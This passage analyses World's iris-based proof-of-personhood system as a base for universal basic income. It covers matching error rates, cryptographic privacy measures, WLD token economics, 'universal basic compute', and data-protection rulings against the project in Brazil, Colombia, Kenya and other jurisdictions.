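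The comparison in step 4 measures the share of bits that differ between two codes, known as the Hamming distance. Codes from different eyes differ in about half their bits by chance, so their distance is around 0.5. Because people tilt their heads, the software tries several rotations and keeps the closest match, as *Quick Primer* explains. This lowers the average distance between different eyes to about 0.45 for World's codes. Two scans of the same eye taken weeks apart typically have a distance of 0.2, according to WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, which reproduces a chapter of World's white paper. World treats two codes as coming from the same eye if their distance is below a threshold, set somewhere from 0.3 to 0.38.

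### Proving enrolment without giving a name

A website or a fund never needs to see the iris code. Each member's phone holds a secret number, and World keeps a public list with one entry per member, computed irreversibly from that number. The member then gives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that their number matches an entry on the list without revealing anything else.

In a standard illustration, a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. His friend wants to convince him that they differ without telling him which is which. He shows her one ball, hides both behind his back, and shows her one again, and she says whether he switched. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. World ID does something similar with mathematics. The phone proves that it knows the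 secret behind one of the entries on the list without showing which one.

A fund must also stop the same holder from claiming twice, so the phone computes another number, called a nullifier, from its secret and the name of the payment, such as "March 2027". A second claim for March would produce the same nullifier, and the fund would refuse the claim. The nullifier for April looks unrelated, so the fund can't use it to follow a recipient from month to month or to find the same person on a dating site. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reports that the version released in April 2026 uses single-use nullifiers to prevent this kind of tracking.

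### Splitting the iris codes

People can't replace their eyes, so a leak from a central database of iris codes would be dangerous. The Worldcoin Foundation originally hosted the whole database itself, according to *MPC for Iris Code Uniqueness* by TACEO, a cryptography firm that worked on the replacement. Since May 2024 World has split each code among several parties, none of which can read it.

To split the number 7 among three parties, for example, World could choose 4 and 9 at random and then add a third digit, 4, so that the total ends in 7. No party can work out the 7 from its own digit. The parties can add two secret numbers by each adding the digits it holds. Counting the bits that differ between two codes also requires multiplication, for which the parties have to exchange messages. *Large-Scale MPC* (2024) describes how to do this for millions of codes. The parties learn whether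 the new code matches an old one, but not what either code is.

This protection fails if enough of the parties pool their shares. It also begins only after the scan, so an Orb with altered software could copy someone's images before anything is split. Least Authority's *Worldcoin MPC Protocol for Uniqueness Check Final Audit Report*, an independent audit, covers the software for the uniqueness check and for sign-ups, but not the Orb's own software.

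### False matches among a billion people

Suppose *N* people have enrolled, and *f* is the probability that the system mistakes one person for another. A newcomer gets in only if she avoids a false match with all *N* of them, so the probability that the system wrongly rejects her is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

The chance that a newcomer falsely matches someone already registered is about *N·f* when the result is small, where *N* is the number of people registered and *f* is the false match rate. World's white paper cites a false match rate of 1.1 in 10 million for a single eye, from work by John Daugman, who invented iris codes. At that rate, a newcomer to a register of one billion people would match 110 strangers on average, and the system would reject practically everyone.

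Using both eyes solves this only if the system counts someone as a duplicate when both eyes match. If a match on either eye were enough, *f* would roughly double, and at Daugman's rate the system would reject half of all newcomers once 3 million people had joined. World concluded that it must require both to match. If errors in the two eyes are independent, *f* is then the square of the one-eye rate. But a cheat can then enrol twice if the system fails to recognise just one of their eyes.

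The white paper gives one-eye error rates for three systems. The last two columns below show what they imply when both eyes must match.

| System | False match rate for one eye | Newcomers wrongly rejected at one billion | Second enrolments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| World's cautious early estimate | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| Daugman's | 1.1 in 10 million | 1 in 83,000 | 0.03% |
| NEC's | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 8.8% |

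NEC's system would almost never reject an honest newcomer, but if each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times to get a second ID would have about a 60% chance of succeeding. A looser threshold would catch more cheats but also reject more honest people.

World states that its own algorithm has a false match rate of 1 in 40 trillion. At that rate, a system with one billion people enrolled would wrongly reject 1 in 40,000 newcomers, and it would already have wrongly rejected about 12,500 people while growing to that size. The expected number of false matches is only about four for the first 17 million people but around 800,000 for 8 billion, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the population. For the same reason, a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. *Iris entropy capacity* applies this reasoning to biometrics.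 At World's stated rate, the first false match would probably have occurred by about 7.4 million enrolments.

### How good the evidence for these rates is

The figure of 1 in 40 trillion appears to have been calculated, not measured. The white paper gives a probability of 1.6 in 10 million that codes from two different eyes are closer than 0.38, and squaring that gives almost exactly 1 in 40 trillion. Squaring assumes that a false match in one eye doesn't make a false match in the other more likely, but blur or drooping eyelids could easily affect both eyes. If the second eye falsely matched in one out of every 1,000 cases where the first did, the system would wrongly reject about 15% of newcomers once one billion people had enrolled.

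World also tested the algorithm on 2.5 million pairs of iris images, and it classified every pair correctly. If the pairs were independent, this result would show with 95% confidence that the error rate for one eye is below about 1 in 830,000. With that bound squared to cover both eyes, the system could still reject as many as 1 in 700 newcomers once one billion people had enrolled. The images came from only 303 people, so the pairs were far from independent and the evidence is weaker than this calculation assumes. The images were also not collected in the field, and the white paper acknowledges that World needs larger and more diverse datasets.

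Better evidence comes from a border-crossing programme in the Middle East. *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons* (2005) compared every pair among 632,500 iris images from people of 152 nationalities, and found a false match rate below 1 in 200 billion with reasonable thresholds. That rate is for one eye, so World's claim about a billion people is quite believable. Missed matches are harder to get rid of. In a 2018 test by NIST, the US standards institute, the most accurate program missed 1 in 175 genuine matches, even at a lenient false match rate of 1 in 100,000.

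Iris recognition can therefore probably work at this scale. It is less clear how well the Orb works in a shopping centre, with people who are tired, ill or in a hurry. Forrester mentions eye disorders and alcohol, which dilates the pupil, as things that can make iris scans less accurate. Such an error would lock an employee out of an office, but in a uniqueness check it could let someone enrol twice.

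### Who controls the check

Tools for Humanity was the only maker of Orbs when it announced plans to decentralise in 2023. Hackaday found that most of the hardware designs were public, but not those for the parts that prevent tampering. Publishing those designs might help forgers, which is a reasonable excuse for secrecy, but keeping them secret also means that nobody else can make a complete Orb without the company's help.

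The company also develops the matching algorithm, and the threshold is one of the algorithm's settings. Someone with a stake in both the network and an AI company could be tempted to adjust the threshold, either to gain members or to avoid compensating them. Outsiders would struggle to notice a small change because they would need to know the error rates in actual use, which the people who chose the threshold are best placed to measure.

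Software updates could matter even more to someone who already receives payments. World expects a new version of the iris code about once a year, according to its white paper. It can keep the old codes in a separate set and check newcomers against both old and new codes, so nobody has to be scanned again immediately. But if the old codes are much less accurate, World may eventually need to recompute them from the original images. People who still have those images on their phones may be able to do this at home, and everyone else would have to go back to an Orb. A fund that stopped paying people until they had updated their codes would cut off those who had lost their phones and lived far from an Orb.

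The issuer of a credential normally decides whether to revoke it, and the World project issues the credential from an Orb scan. World ID 4.0 gives outsiders a larger role by letting other organisations issue their own credentials. World is also open-sourcing the protocol so that any app can use it, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). This makes World less dominant in identity checks generally, but not in the check that a UBI depends on, which is whether each person is unique. World's app became available in more than 150 countries in October, but proof of human still requires an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

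Appeals are the weakest point. The white paper's chapter on biometrics gives formulas for how many people the system will wrongly reject but no procedure for helping them. World's privacy measures would also make an appeal harder. When the system rejects someone, the parties holding the split codes learn only that there was a match. World says it doesn't keep the photographs, so they can't compare two and see that they show different people. A fair appeal would need other evidence, such as a passport or a witness, and an official with the power to overrule the match.

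### What a wrongly rejected person loses

If the fund paid $1,000 a month, a wrongly rejected newcomer would lose $6,000 during a six-month appeal unless the fund paid arrears. Even then, she would have to borrow or go without in the meantime. Another scan may not help, because her irises will still resemble those of the person she was mistaken for.

The operator would have little financial reason to correct wrongful rejections quickly. If 12,500 people out of a billion were wrongly rejected, they would lose a total of $12.5 million a month, while the fund paid out $1 trillion a month. A company that cared about its reputation might still treat them well, and could afford to, but they would be too few and too scattered to force the company to do so.

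The system accepts only sharp images that show enough of the iris, so it also excludes people whose eyes can't provide them. If this affected 1 in 1,000 people, it would exclude a million out of a billion, 80 times as many as false matches would at World's stated rate. Biometric welfare schemes have already excluded people for similar reasons. World could offer another way to enrol, but cheats could then enrol twice unless the second route could detect people who had already used the first.

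### Sold, shared and coerced accounts

The cryptography proves that whoever requests a payment has a valid secret, but not that they are the person whose eyes the Orb scanned. The World Foundation conceded in an August 2026 letter to US financial regulators, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program*, that people may steal, transfer or share digital credentials. It also listed these risks of digital identity in general: concentration among a few providers, inaccessible recovery processes and the exclusion of people who can't use a technology.

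A regular income makes selling an account tempting. Someone who urgently needs money might accept $2,000 for an account that would bring the buyer $12,000 in the first year. The fund would receive one valid claim per person, with no sign of fraud. Because zero-knowledge proofs hide who is claiming, the fund would also find it hard to detect one buyer collecting on a thousand accounts. An abusive relative or employer could also take the money by keeping the victim's phone.

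World ID 4.0 lets people recover their accounts and replace their keys. If people who sold their accounts could always recover them by returning to an Orb, buyers would pay less because they might lose the account the next day. Recovery would help victims of coercion less, since they may be afraid to go to an Orb.

As another remedy, the World Foundation's letter recommends "human continuity" checks, which confirm that the person acting now is the one who enrolled. These would stop many buyers, but every extra check also stops some honest people. If recipients had to scan an iris each month and the system missed 1 in 175 genuine matches, about 1 in 15 people would fail at least once a year, assuming the errors were independent. In the letter, the foundation asked regulators to recognise such checks in their rules for issuers of stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value). That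 could increase demand for what World sells, though the foundation also asked regulators not to favour any particular provider or technology.

### Who has enrolled and who pays

By January 2026 World had verified more than 17 million of its nearly 40 million app users, according to Biometric Update. At the pace since May 2025, it would need about 130 years to reach its goal of one billion. People had used World ID more than 450 million times, according to an April 2026 press release on Business Wire. Some coverage has mistaken this figure for the number of users.

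Most of the demand World now hopes to meet comes from businesses:

- **Dating:** Tinder uses World ID to check ages in Japan, where its previous process typically took half an hour and the new one takes two minutes. In April 2026 it extended its support to the United States, according to Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV AI agent management role with selfie biometrics*.
- **Games:** Razer began using it in 2025 for servers and game modes that exclude bots.
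- **Meetings and contracts:** Zoom is adding it to detect deepfakes, and DocuSign is offering it as a premium feature.
- **Tickets:** the band Thirty Seconds to Mars will reserve some tickets on its 2027 tour for verified humans.
- **AI agents:** AgentKit, launched in March 2026, lets an agent show that it is acting for a verified person.
- **Banking:** tools launched in October 2026 combine liveness checks with credentials and verification of AI agents, as described by Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*.

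The businesses are supposed to pay, while people use their IDs for free. *Prevent Double Human*, from signumgc's newsletter for investors, reported in spring 2026 that companies would pay a fee for each of their users, but that the fee was not yet active. Coinlive later reported that both the protocol and the organisations that issue credentials would be able to charge. World still relies on investors. Pantera Capital led July's sale of WLD tokens, which buyers could not immediately resell (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*).

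This could become a sound business without a UBI, and the fees might one day pay for an identity system that poor countries could use for free. So far, though, the search for revenue has led World to focus on rich countries. In June 2026, shortly after laying off staff, Tools for Humanity said it would concentrate on the US, the UK, Germany, Japan and South Korea and reduce its presence in most other markets. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* points out that the new plan doesn't mention UBI. Those five countries have many banks and dating apps that can pay for verification, but less than a tenth of the world's population.

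The company also wants 95% of its Orbs to be self-service by the end of 2026. That would make enrolment cheaper, but often no staff would be there to help when a scan fails or to notice that someone standing behind the user is telling her what to do.

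## Paying people in a company's own token or in computing power

World pays people in its own token, WLD, and Altman has suggested giving everyone a share of AI computing capacity. Either way, people would depend on a company for both the payment and its value.

### How World allocates and releases WLD

When WLD launched in July 2023, World capped the supply at 10 billion tokens for 15 years. CoinDesk's *Worldcoin Releases Tokenomics, Report Geofenced for Some Countries* (2023) reported the allocation below, which raised insiders' share from 20% to 25%. The dollar values are theoretical, because selling this many tokens would push the price down.

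| Recipients | Share | Tokens | Value at $0.34 (November 2026) | Value at $11.82 (March 2024 peak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 75% | 7.5 billion | $2.55 billion | $88.7 billion |
| Investors | 13.5% | 1.35 billion | $459 million | $16 billion |
| Initial development team | 9.8% | 980 million | $333 million | $11.6 billion |
| Reserve | 1.7% | 170 million | $58 million | $2 billion |

The "community" share covers more than grants to users. The World Foundation also pays Orb operators and partners in WLD, and it transferred 93.7 million tokens to Tools for Humanity for work done in 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *World Foundation Remains Focused on Building WLD-Native Economy Across World Protocol*. In March 2026, a subsidiary of the foundation sold $65 million of WLD to four private buyers to fund Orb production, according to The Defiant's *World Foundation Completes $65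 Million Worldcoin Token Sale* (2026). At the average price of $0.27, that is about 239 million tokens. Together, these two transactions come to nearly twice the reserve, so many of the tokens presumably came from the community's share.

World releases its WLD tokens gradually. At launch no more than 143 million could circulate, and 100 million of those were on loan to trading firms outside the US. WLD reached $3.31 on its first day, which implied that the whole supply was worth $33 billion, but at most 1.4% of the tokens could be traded.

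Investors and staff originally had their tokens locked up for three years, and in July 2024 World extended this to five years for most of them. By April 2026, 4.9 billion tokens had unlocked and 3.3 billion were circulating, according to *Worldcoin Slashes Token Unlocks by Nearly Half, Will It Impact Price?* (Bashir, 2026). In July 2026 the daily release fell from 5.1 million tokens to 2.9 million. The community's part halved to 1.6 million, while the part for investors and staff fell by only about a third, to 1.3 million. Investors and staff now receive 45% of newly unlocked tokens, up from 37%.

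### What a grant is worth

WLD fell from its $11.82 peak to a low of $0.23 in May 2026 (CoinMarketCap's *Worldcoin price*). It had recovered to $0.59 by 20 October but was down to $0.47 four days later (EconoTimes' *Worldcoin (WLD) Slides 13.44% to $0.4669 in Latest Snapshot*). On 5 November it was at $0.34 (EconoTimes' *Worldcoin (WLD) Down 10.94% Over 24 Hours in Latest Market Data*).

Grants have varied by country and over time. Blockworks' *World's killer consumer app might be UBI* estimated that the average user had received about 50 WLD in total. That would have been worth $29 on 20 October and $17 on 5 November. At the November price, an income of $1,000 a month would require about 2,900 WLD each month, nearly 60 times the average user's total.

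People who sold earlier often did better. Blockworks estimates that the grants were worth a total of $1.61 billion when valued at roughly the time World distributed them, over three times what the project has raised from investors. The money was significant for many recipients, but nobody can plan next month's rent around a payment that may lose 40% of its value in two weeks. The grants also may not last. The Defiant's *World Enters 'Phase 3,' Extends Proof of Human to AI Agents* reports that the project is winding down its use of token incentives to grow.

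Holding the tokens for interest has been risky too. HODL FM reported that World's app advertised 18% annual interest on a user's first 1,000 WLD, though the company warned on Business Wire that such rates can change. At the start of 2026, 1,000 WLD was worth more than $500. A full year's interest at 18% would bring the total to 1,180 WLD, worth about $400 at the November price.

### Paying a billion people

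A UBI of $100 a month for one billion people would cost $1.2 trillion a year. At November's price, the 3.56 billion tokens circulating in late July were worth about $1.2 billion, enough to fund the payments for about nine hours. The full supply of 10 billion tokens would fund them for about a day. If World divided the community's entire share among a billion people, each would get a single payment of 7.5 WLD, worth $2.55.

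A higher price would not solve the problem. Suppose World gave out 500 million tokens a year, which would use up a full community share in 15 years. Each token would have to sell for $2,400, about 7,000 times the November price. Most recipients would sell their tokens to buy food and pay rent, so other people would have to spend $1.2 trillion a year buying them. World's governance could increase the supply only after the first 15 years, and by at most 1.5% a year, or 150 million tokens in the first year of increases. At today's price, that would give each of a billion people 5 cents.

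AI profits don't currently flow into WLD. When the World Foundation sold tokens in July, it said they carried no "rights to profits or returns", according to The Block's *World Foundation raises $52.5 million in WLD token sale with one-year lockup* (2026). A spokesperson said buyers got no equity in Tools for Humanity. A holder can therefore make money only if somebody later pays more for the token or World uses its fees in a way that raises demand for it.

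An AI company could fund a UBI by buying WLD every month and giving it to recipients, but the recipients would do better with dollars. Suppose the company spends $100 million a month on WLD and is the only buyer. That money goes to recipients selling last month's tokens and to any insiders who want to sell theirs. If insiders sell $10 million worth, recipients collect only $90 million. Recipients would get the full $100 million if the company paid them in USDC, a stablecoin tied to the dollar that World's app already handles. Someone who held a lot of WLD and had influence over the AI company would have a reason to prefer paying recipients in WLD.

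### How sales by users and insiders affect each other

Users and insiders sell into the same market, so each group's sales lower the price for the other. Suppose buyers bring $1 million of new money a day, and everyone sells tokens as soon as they unlock. If only the community's 1.6 million tokens were for sale, the price would be about $0.63 and the community would collect the whole $1 million. When insiders also sell their 1.3 million, the price drops to about $0.34, and the community gets $552,000 while insiders get $448,000. Someone who took the grant to pay a bill can't wait for a better price, as an investor usually can.

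Real markets are more complicated, because many holders don't sell and traders bet on future prices. But expected sales by insiders do seem to affect the price. When World announced the longer lock-ups in July 2024, WLD rose by 15%, according to CoinDesk's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin Surges 15% as Investor and Team Lockup Extended* (2024). The decision helped users who still held tokens and made insiders wait longer for their money, but it also raised the value of insiders' tokens.

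Insiders gain if enrolment increases demand for WLD. More verified people make the network more useful to apps that might pay for it, and traders may buy in anticipation. But new users who receive grants also add to the supply on the market when they sell them. The Defiant's *Ongoing Unlocks Pressure WLD Despite Record Activity on World Chain* reported that the circulating supply had grown by nearly 19% in two months, and quoted an analyst who thought releases on this scale would hold back the price regardless of how much adoption grew.

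The record since then supports him. In May 2025 all WLD tokens were worth about $1,000 per verified person. By July 2026 the network had verified more than 18 million people, but at November's price the tokens were worth only $3.4 billion, or less than $190 a person. Someone with 2% of the tokens might expect to gain less than $4 from each new user, compared with $20 in the earlier model of displacement. For a 10% owner of an AI company, a duty to pay 0.3% of each displaced worker's compensation would now outweigh that reward. The conflict of interest is much weaker at this price, though it would grow again if WLD recovered.

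Some investors hold stakes on both sides without running either company. In April 2026 Eightco (2026), a listed company (ticker ORBS), reported a $90 million investment in OpenAI and 283 million WLD worth about $77 million. By late July it held 302 million WLD, around 8% of the circulating supply. World now takes 104 days to release that many tokens, so if Eightco had to sell quickly, the value of users' grants could fall sharply.

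### What World can earn in fees

If apps paid World $5 a year for each verified person, a network of a billion people would collect $5 billion a year. That would be a good business, but it would fund a UBI of only 42 cents a month each. Growth wouldn't raise that amount, because every new member would bring another $5 in fees and another person to pay.

World could earn more by handling the payments. Its app offers lending and other services run by third parties, and an app can often take a commission on such services. The project also planned to launch a payment card in the US in early 2026. Shops pay a fee on card purchases, part of which usually goes to the card's issuer and its partners. If a billion people spent their $100 a month through World's card and World kept 0.5%, it would collect $6 billion a year, about five times the value of all the WLD in circulation. World would then have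 a strong interest in a UBI even if someone else provided all the money, and it would want recipients to use its card.

World's blockchain, World Chain, is a less obvious source of income. Its native currency is ether, which World does not issue, though people can also pay transaction fees in WLD, according to Fortune (2024). The project subsidises these fees for verified users, and a technical proposal from Worldcoin would set the subsidies in ether. Heavy use of the chain can therefore create little demand for WLD, and verified users may cost the network money until apps or other users pay enough to cover the subsidies.

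### World's defence

World can reply that its early investors took a real risk and have not done especially well. Investors have put about $240 million into Tools for Humanity, and the 1.35 billion tokens set aside for them are worth less than twice that, though they also hold equity in the company. Their tokens were worth $16 billion at the peak, but lock-ups limited how much they could sell. This is a good answer to the charge that insiders have already made a fortune at users' expense, but it is less useful for judging a UBI, which would have to keep paying people long after investors had recovered their money.

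World also points to the 75% of tokens allocated to the community, most of which have not yet reached users. If 18 million people had each received 50 WLD, the total would be 900 million tokens, or 12% of the community's share. Investors and the initial team were allotted 2.33 billion. World may give users much more later, but the amount depends on decisions that recipients don't control.

World also argues in its defence that enrolment is voluntary. WLD is unavailable in some places, so people there enrol without being paid. Users can also sell the tokens on open exchanges, unlike scrip, which holds its full value only in an employer's shops. But $17 means more to someone who is short of food than to a software engineer, and regulators in several countries have ruled on whether people can freely consent to a scan when a payment depends on it. If World became the only way to collect a basic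 income, few people could afford to refuse.

### Universal basic compute

On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, Altman wondered whether people might receive "universal basic compute" instead of a basic income. Everyone would get a share of the computing capacity behind a future model he called GPT-7. They could use it, resell it or donate it to something like cancer research.

A share of computing capacity has one clear advantage over WLD because businesses buy capacity to get work done. If a translation agency replaces its staff with AI, it will spend some of its former wage bill on computing, and a translator who owned part of the capacity could recover some of her lost income. But to pay a billion people $100 a month, the capacity they owned would have to sell for $1.2 trillion a year. If they owned 10% of all capacity, the total would have to sell for $12 trillion a year, about a tenth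 of world output.

The supplier would strongly influence the price people get for reselling their allowance, because it would be selling the same thing. Suppose each person gets an allowance that costs $1,000 a year at the supplier's list price. Someone who wants cash has to undercut the supplier, and might get $800. If the supplier then cuts its price by 90%, the allowance will sell for less than $100. A person who uses the allowance loses nothing, because it still covers the same amount of work, but a person living on the proceeds loses most of her income. The supplier might cut its price without any bad motive, since AI prices often fall as the technology improves.

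A fixed share of capacity, which is closer to Altman's suggestion, would hold its value better. If capacity grew tenfold while the price fell by 90%, the share would still be worth $1,000 at list price. Recipients would depend on the supplier to report its capacity honestly, and on its decisions about which models they could use and how long they had to wait.

Altman's version allows resale, but a supplier would have good reason to restrict it, because each resold allowance may replace a full-price sale. OpenAI's business terms have barred customers from selling their API keys, the codes that give programs access to its models, without its consent. If recipients couldn't resell, the supplier could serve many of them when its machines would otherwise sit idle. An allowance with a list price of $1,000 might then cost only $200 to provide. The company could advertise a $1,000 benefit, but the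 translator couldn't sell it to pay her rent.

Paying people in cash would avoid most of these problems. The supplier could sell the computing capacity and distribute the proceeds, and anyone who wanted computing power could buy some. An allowance would be better than cash mainly if computing power became so scarce that large customers bought nearly all of it and ordinary people couldn't afford any.

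## What regulators have ordered World to do

World's token grants have attracted many people who need the money, and this has repeatedly brought the project into conflict with data protection law. Since the start of 2024, authorities or courts in at least 11 jurisdictions have told World to stop paying people, stop scanning them, delete their data or change its procedures.

| Jurisdiction | Authority and date | Order | Last known position |
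|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Data Protection Agency, March 2024 | Stop collecting biometric data for up to three months | Ban expired; agency issued a warning in February 2026 |
| Portugal | Data protection commission, March 2024 | Stop collecting biometric data for 90 days | Order expired |
| Hong Kong | Privacy Commissioner, May 2024 | Stop scanning faces and irises | No known reversal |
| South Korea | Personal Information Protection Commission, September 2024 | Pay fines and change procedures | World still operates |
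| Bavaria | State data protection office, December 2024 | Offer full deletion and obtain explicit consent | World appealed; no known outcome |
| Brazil | National Data Protection Authority (ANPD), January 2025 | Stop paying for iris scans | Upheld in August 2025; investigation continued |
| Kenya | High Court, May 2025 | Delete all biometric data | No known reversal |
| Indonesia | Communications ministry, May 2025 | Suspend operations | No known reversal |
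| Philippines | National Privacy Commission, October 2025 | Stop collecting and processing personal data | World said it would seek reconsideration |
| Colombia | Superintendency of Industry and Commerce, October 2025 | Close permanently and delete sensitive data | Final since June 2026 |
| Thailand | Personal data protection committee, November 2025 | Stop scanning and delete 1.2 million people's data | No known reversal |

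Authorities read one another's decisions, so these 11 verdicts aren't independent. The Philippine commission noted suspensions elsewhere, and a member of the ANPD's board mentioned investigations in several other countries. But some authorities also did substantial work of their own. Hong Kong officials, for instance, executed warrants at six World premises.

### Payment and free consent

European, Brazilian and Colombian data protection laws give special protection to biometric data that identify people. A company usually needs a person's freely given and informed consent to collect such data. The dispute in Brazil was mainly about whether consent is freely given when a company pays for it.

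The ANPD opened its investigation in November 2024, soon after World launched in Brazil. In January 2025 the regulator banned compensation, in WLD or any other form, for World IDs created by scanning people's irises in the country. Scanning without payment remained legal. The regulator also told the company to name the person responsible for processing the data, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Brazil bans Sam Altman’s Tools for Humanity from paying for iris scans* (2025).

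*Voto nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD* (Sabbat, 2025), the board vote that led to the final refusal, explains why the ANPD objected to payment. Payment influences poorer people's decisions more, which makes their consent less free. It can also become a person's only reason to enrol, so that they give little thought to the risks. Many people apparently didn't know that World was using their data to create a global digital identity. Sabbat added that World had concentrated its sites in outlying districts where many people had low incomes.

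World said it complied with the law and denied paying for scans, A Gazeta do Amapá reported. It appealed immediately, and the board dismissed the appeal in February. World then tried twice more to resume payments in a different form.

In March, World proposed that staff at its sites stop helping people with the tokens and that users install a separate mini-app, which would release the tokens gradually as they used the service. It also wanted to rely on fraud prevention instead of consent as its legal basis. Miola (2025), in *Voto nº 11/2025/DIR-IM/CD*, rejected both ideas. The order required World to end the payments, and the mini-app would only "distance" them from the scan. Changing the legal basis could also take away a right, since people can withdraw consent but can't necessarily stop processing that rests on other grounds. The board kept the ban and added a daily fine for any breach.

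World's next plan, in May, was to pay people for recruiting others. People would receive no WLD for their own scan, but 24 hours later they could start inviting friends and earn tokens for each friend who completed a scan. The ANPD's technical staff thought this complied with the order because it removed the direct link between a person's scan and the payment. The board disagreed and upheld the ban on 6 August 2025 (date from Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil*). Sabbat argued that World would still pay only when someone new handed over biometric data.

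The board had the better argument. Under the plan, a scan would have given people the right to earn tokens, and many newcomers would have heard about World from a friend with a financial reason to persuade them. World had told the ANPD that it could suspend payments within about 45 days without endangering its operation. Its repeated attempts to restore payments suggest that it expected far fewer Brazilians to enrol without them.

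The ban is a preventive measure, meant to avoid harm while the investigation continues, so the ANPD had not made a final decision on whether people's earlier consent was valid. A court may now consider similar questions, because São Paulo prosecutors sued Tools for Humanity and Amazon's Brazilian cloud subsidiary in July 2026, according to *Ministério Público processa empresas por escaneamento de íris* (Albuquerque, 2026). The prosecutors say that more than 400,000 people in the city had their irises scanned for rewards of R$300 to R$700, or between a fifth and nearly half of Brazil's monthly minimum wage in 2025. They also accuse World of continuing to reward people with benefits in its app after the ANPD's order.

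The prosecutors want at least R$240 million for collective harm, or about R$600 for each person scanned, close to what World had paid each of them. They also want the company to compensate individuals and delete the data. Gonçalves (2026) reports in *MP processa empresa de escaneamento de irís por práticas abusivas* that Tools for Humanity denies mishandling the data.

The Philippine commission also found that payment had made consent invalid, and it went further than Brazil by stopping all collection and processing. It said World had explained too little and collected more data than it needed to show that someone was human. World called the order a "setback for responsible digital innovation" and said it had spent a year on compliance, including registering with the commission and joining a government test programme. It also said its devices deleted biometric data within seconds.

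Kenya's government suspended enrolment in August 2023, after crowds queued in Nairobi for tokens worth roughly $50. Police dropped a criminal investigation the following June, but a civil case brought by the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights group, continued. In May 2025 the High Court held that World had used tokens to induce consent and had not properly assessed the risks to people's data. It gave the company seven days to delete the data under the data commissioner's supervision.

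### How World recruited its first users

In April 2022, over a year before WLD launched, MIT Technology Review published an investigation by Eileen Guo and Adi Renaldi into how the project found its test users. By then World had scanned about 450,000 people in 24 countries and was using their data to train its algorithms. Guo and Renaldi interviewed more than 35 people in six countries, including Indonesia, Kenya and Sudan. They found that World's representatives had used deceptive marketing, collected more personal data than the company acknowledged and failed to obtain meaningful informed consent. Recruiters offered some people cash or the chance to win wireless earphones.

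The project paid independent contractors for each person they enrolled, so a contractor would lose pay if explaining the risks led someone to decline. A student in Nairobi told the magazine that World was "taking advantage of students". Guo and Renaldi concluded that collecting data this way was "cheaper and easier" where people had little money and few legal protections.

Thirty-five interviews can't show how common these practices were, and World has since changed how it stores iris codes. But authorities in Brazil, Colombia and the Philippines later found that people had a similarly poor understanding of what they were agreeing to, so the problem seems to have continued after the trial.

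### The case for letting people take the money

A ban on payment deprives the people it protects of money. Suppose World offers a woman $50 for a scan, and she understands the risks and still wants the money. The ban costs her $50 and saves her from a risk she was willing to take. Most countries let poor people accept dangerous jobs for pay, and few people would say that poverty makes their employment contracts invalid. Brazil's order is especially open to this objection because scanning remained legal there, so anyone who enrols anyway takes the same risk without being paid.

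The objection is weaker if she doesn't understand what she is giving up. If she would put the risk at $80 after a proper explanation, accepting $50 leaves her $30 worse off. The ANPD argued in part that cash itself stops people from paying attention, so better information might not remove the need for a ban. A worker can also quit a job that turns out worse than expected, but nobody can replace an iris whose code has leaked.

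On the evidence so far, a temporary ban is reasonable, because World has had years to explain itself and several authorities still found its explanations inadequate. A permanent ban would be harder to defend if World could show that people knew what they were agreeing to, for example by testing them before each scan.

A UBI would put people under far more pressure to enrol than these grants did. Radio Santa Fe's *SuperIndustria confirma cierre definitivo en Colombia de World Foundation* (2026) summarises the Colombian authority's view that companies can't make consent to biometric processing depend on economic incentives that affect a person's will. If regulators applied that principle to a UBI, a company could not rely on consent to justify requiring an iris scan for a basic income.

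One solution is to give recipients another way to prove who they are, so that they could refuse a scan without losing the income, though this would bring back the risk of double enrolment. Another is for a legislature to authorise the scans, since Colombian law accepts legal authorisation as an alternative to consent. A law would take the decision away from the company and could also set error limits and a right of appeal.

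### Deletion and withdrawal

European law lets people withdraw consent at any time, and a company that has no other legal ground for keeping their data must then delete it. This right creates a problem for World because it compares each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. If it deletes someone's iris code, it will no longer recognise that person if they try to enrol again.

In December 2024 Bavaria's data protection office ordered World to provide a deletion procedure that complies with European law, within a month of the decision taking effect. It also ordered World to obtain explicit consent for some of its data processing and to delete some data it had collected without a sufficient legal basis. The office is the lead data protection regulator for World in the European Union because Tools for Humanity has its European base in Bavaria.

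World appealed, arguing that its current system makes the data anonymous. Data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous data, so if World won, the right to deletion would not cover the split codes.

Colombia's authority has already rejected World's argument that iris codes were no longer personal data once it had encrypted them and divided them among several parties. According to Radio Santa Fe, the authority replied that the system exists to single people out, and that its ability to recognise someone who has already registered proves that the data is still linked to that person. It accepted encryption and splitting as good security, but said they do not exempt a company from its other duties. This reasoning is hard to answer, because World's design may prevent any one party from reading a code or learning a name, but the system could not detect duplicates if it kept no link to the people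 registered.

World had registered nearly two million people in Colombia and had opened its largest shop there, in Bogotá, less than two months before the closure, according to Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures*. World must have an outside body certify that it has deleted the data. Finance Colombia notes that the decision allows no further appeal and serves as a warning to other foreign firms that process Colombians' data.

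Portugal's commission had raised the same issue in March 2024. It suspended World's data collection for 90 days after complaints that people could not delete their data or withdraw consent, that World gave too little information, and that it had scanned children without their parents' permission. More than 300,000 people in Portugal had enrolled by then. World said it had not heard from the commission about many of these matters before and had zero tolerance for under-age sign-ups.

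A monthly income would be easier to reconcile with deletion than the one-off grants World has paid. With one-off grants, someone who could delete her code and enrol again could collect $50 repeatedly. With a monthly payment, the fund could close her account and delete her code at the end of the month. If she came back in April, she would collect April's payment only once. World would have to give up rewards for joining, which are the payments regulators most object to.

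### Children and poor information

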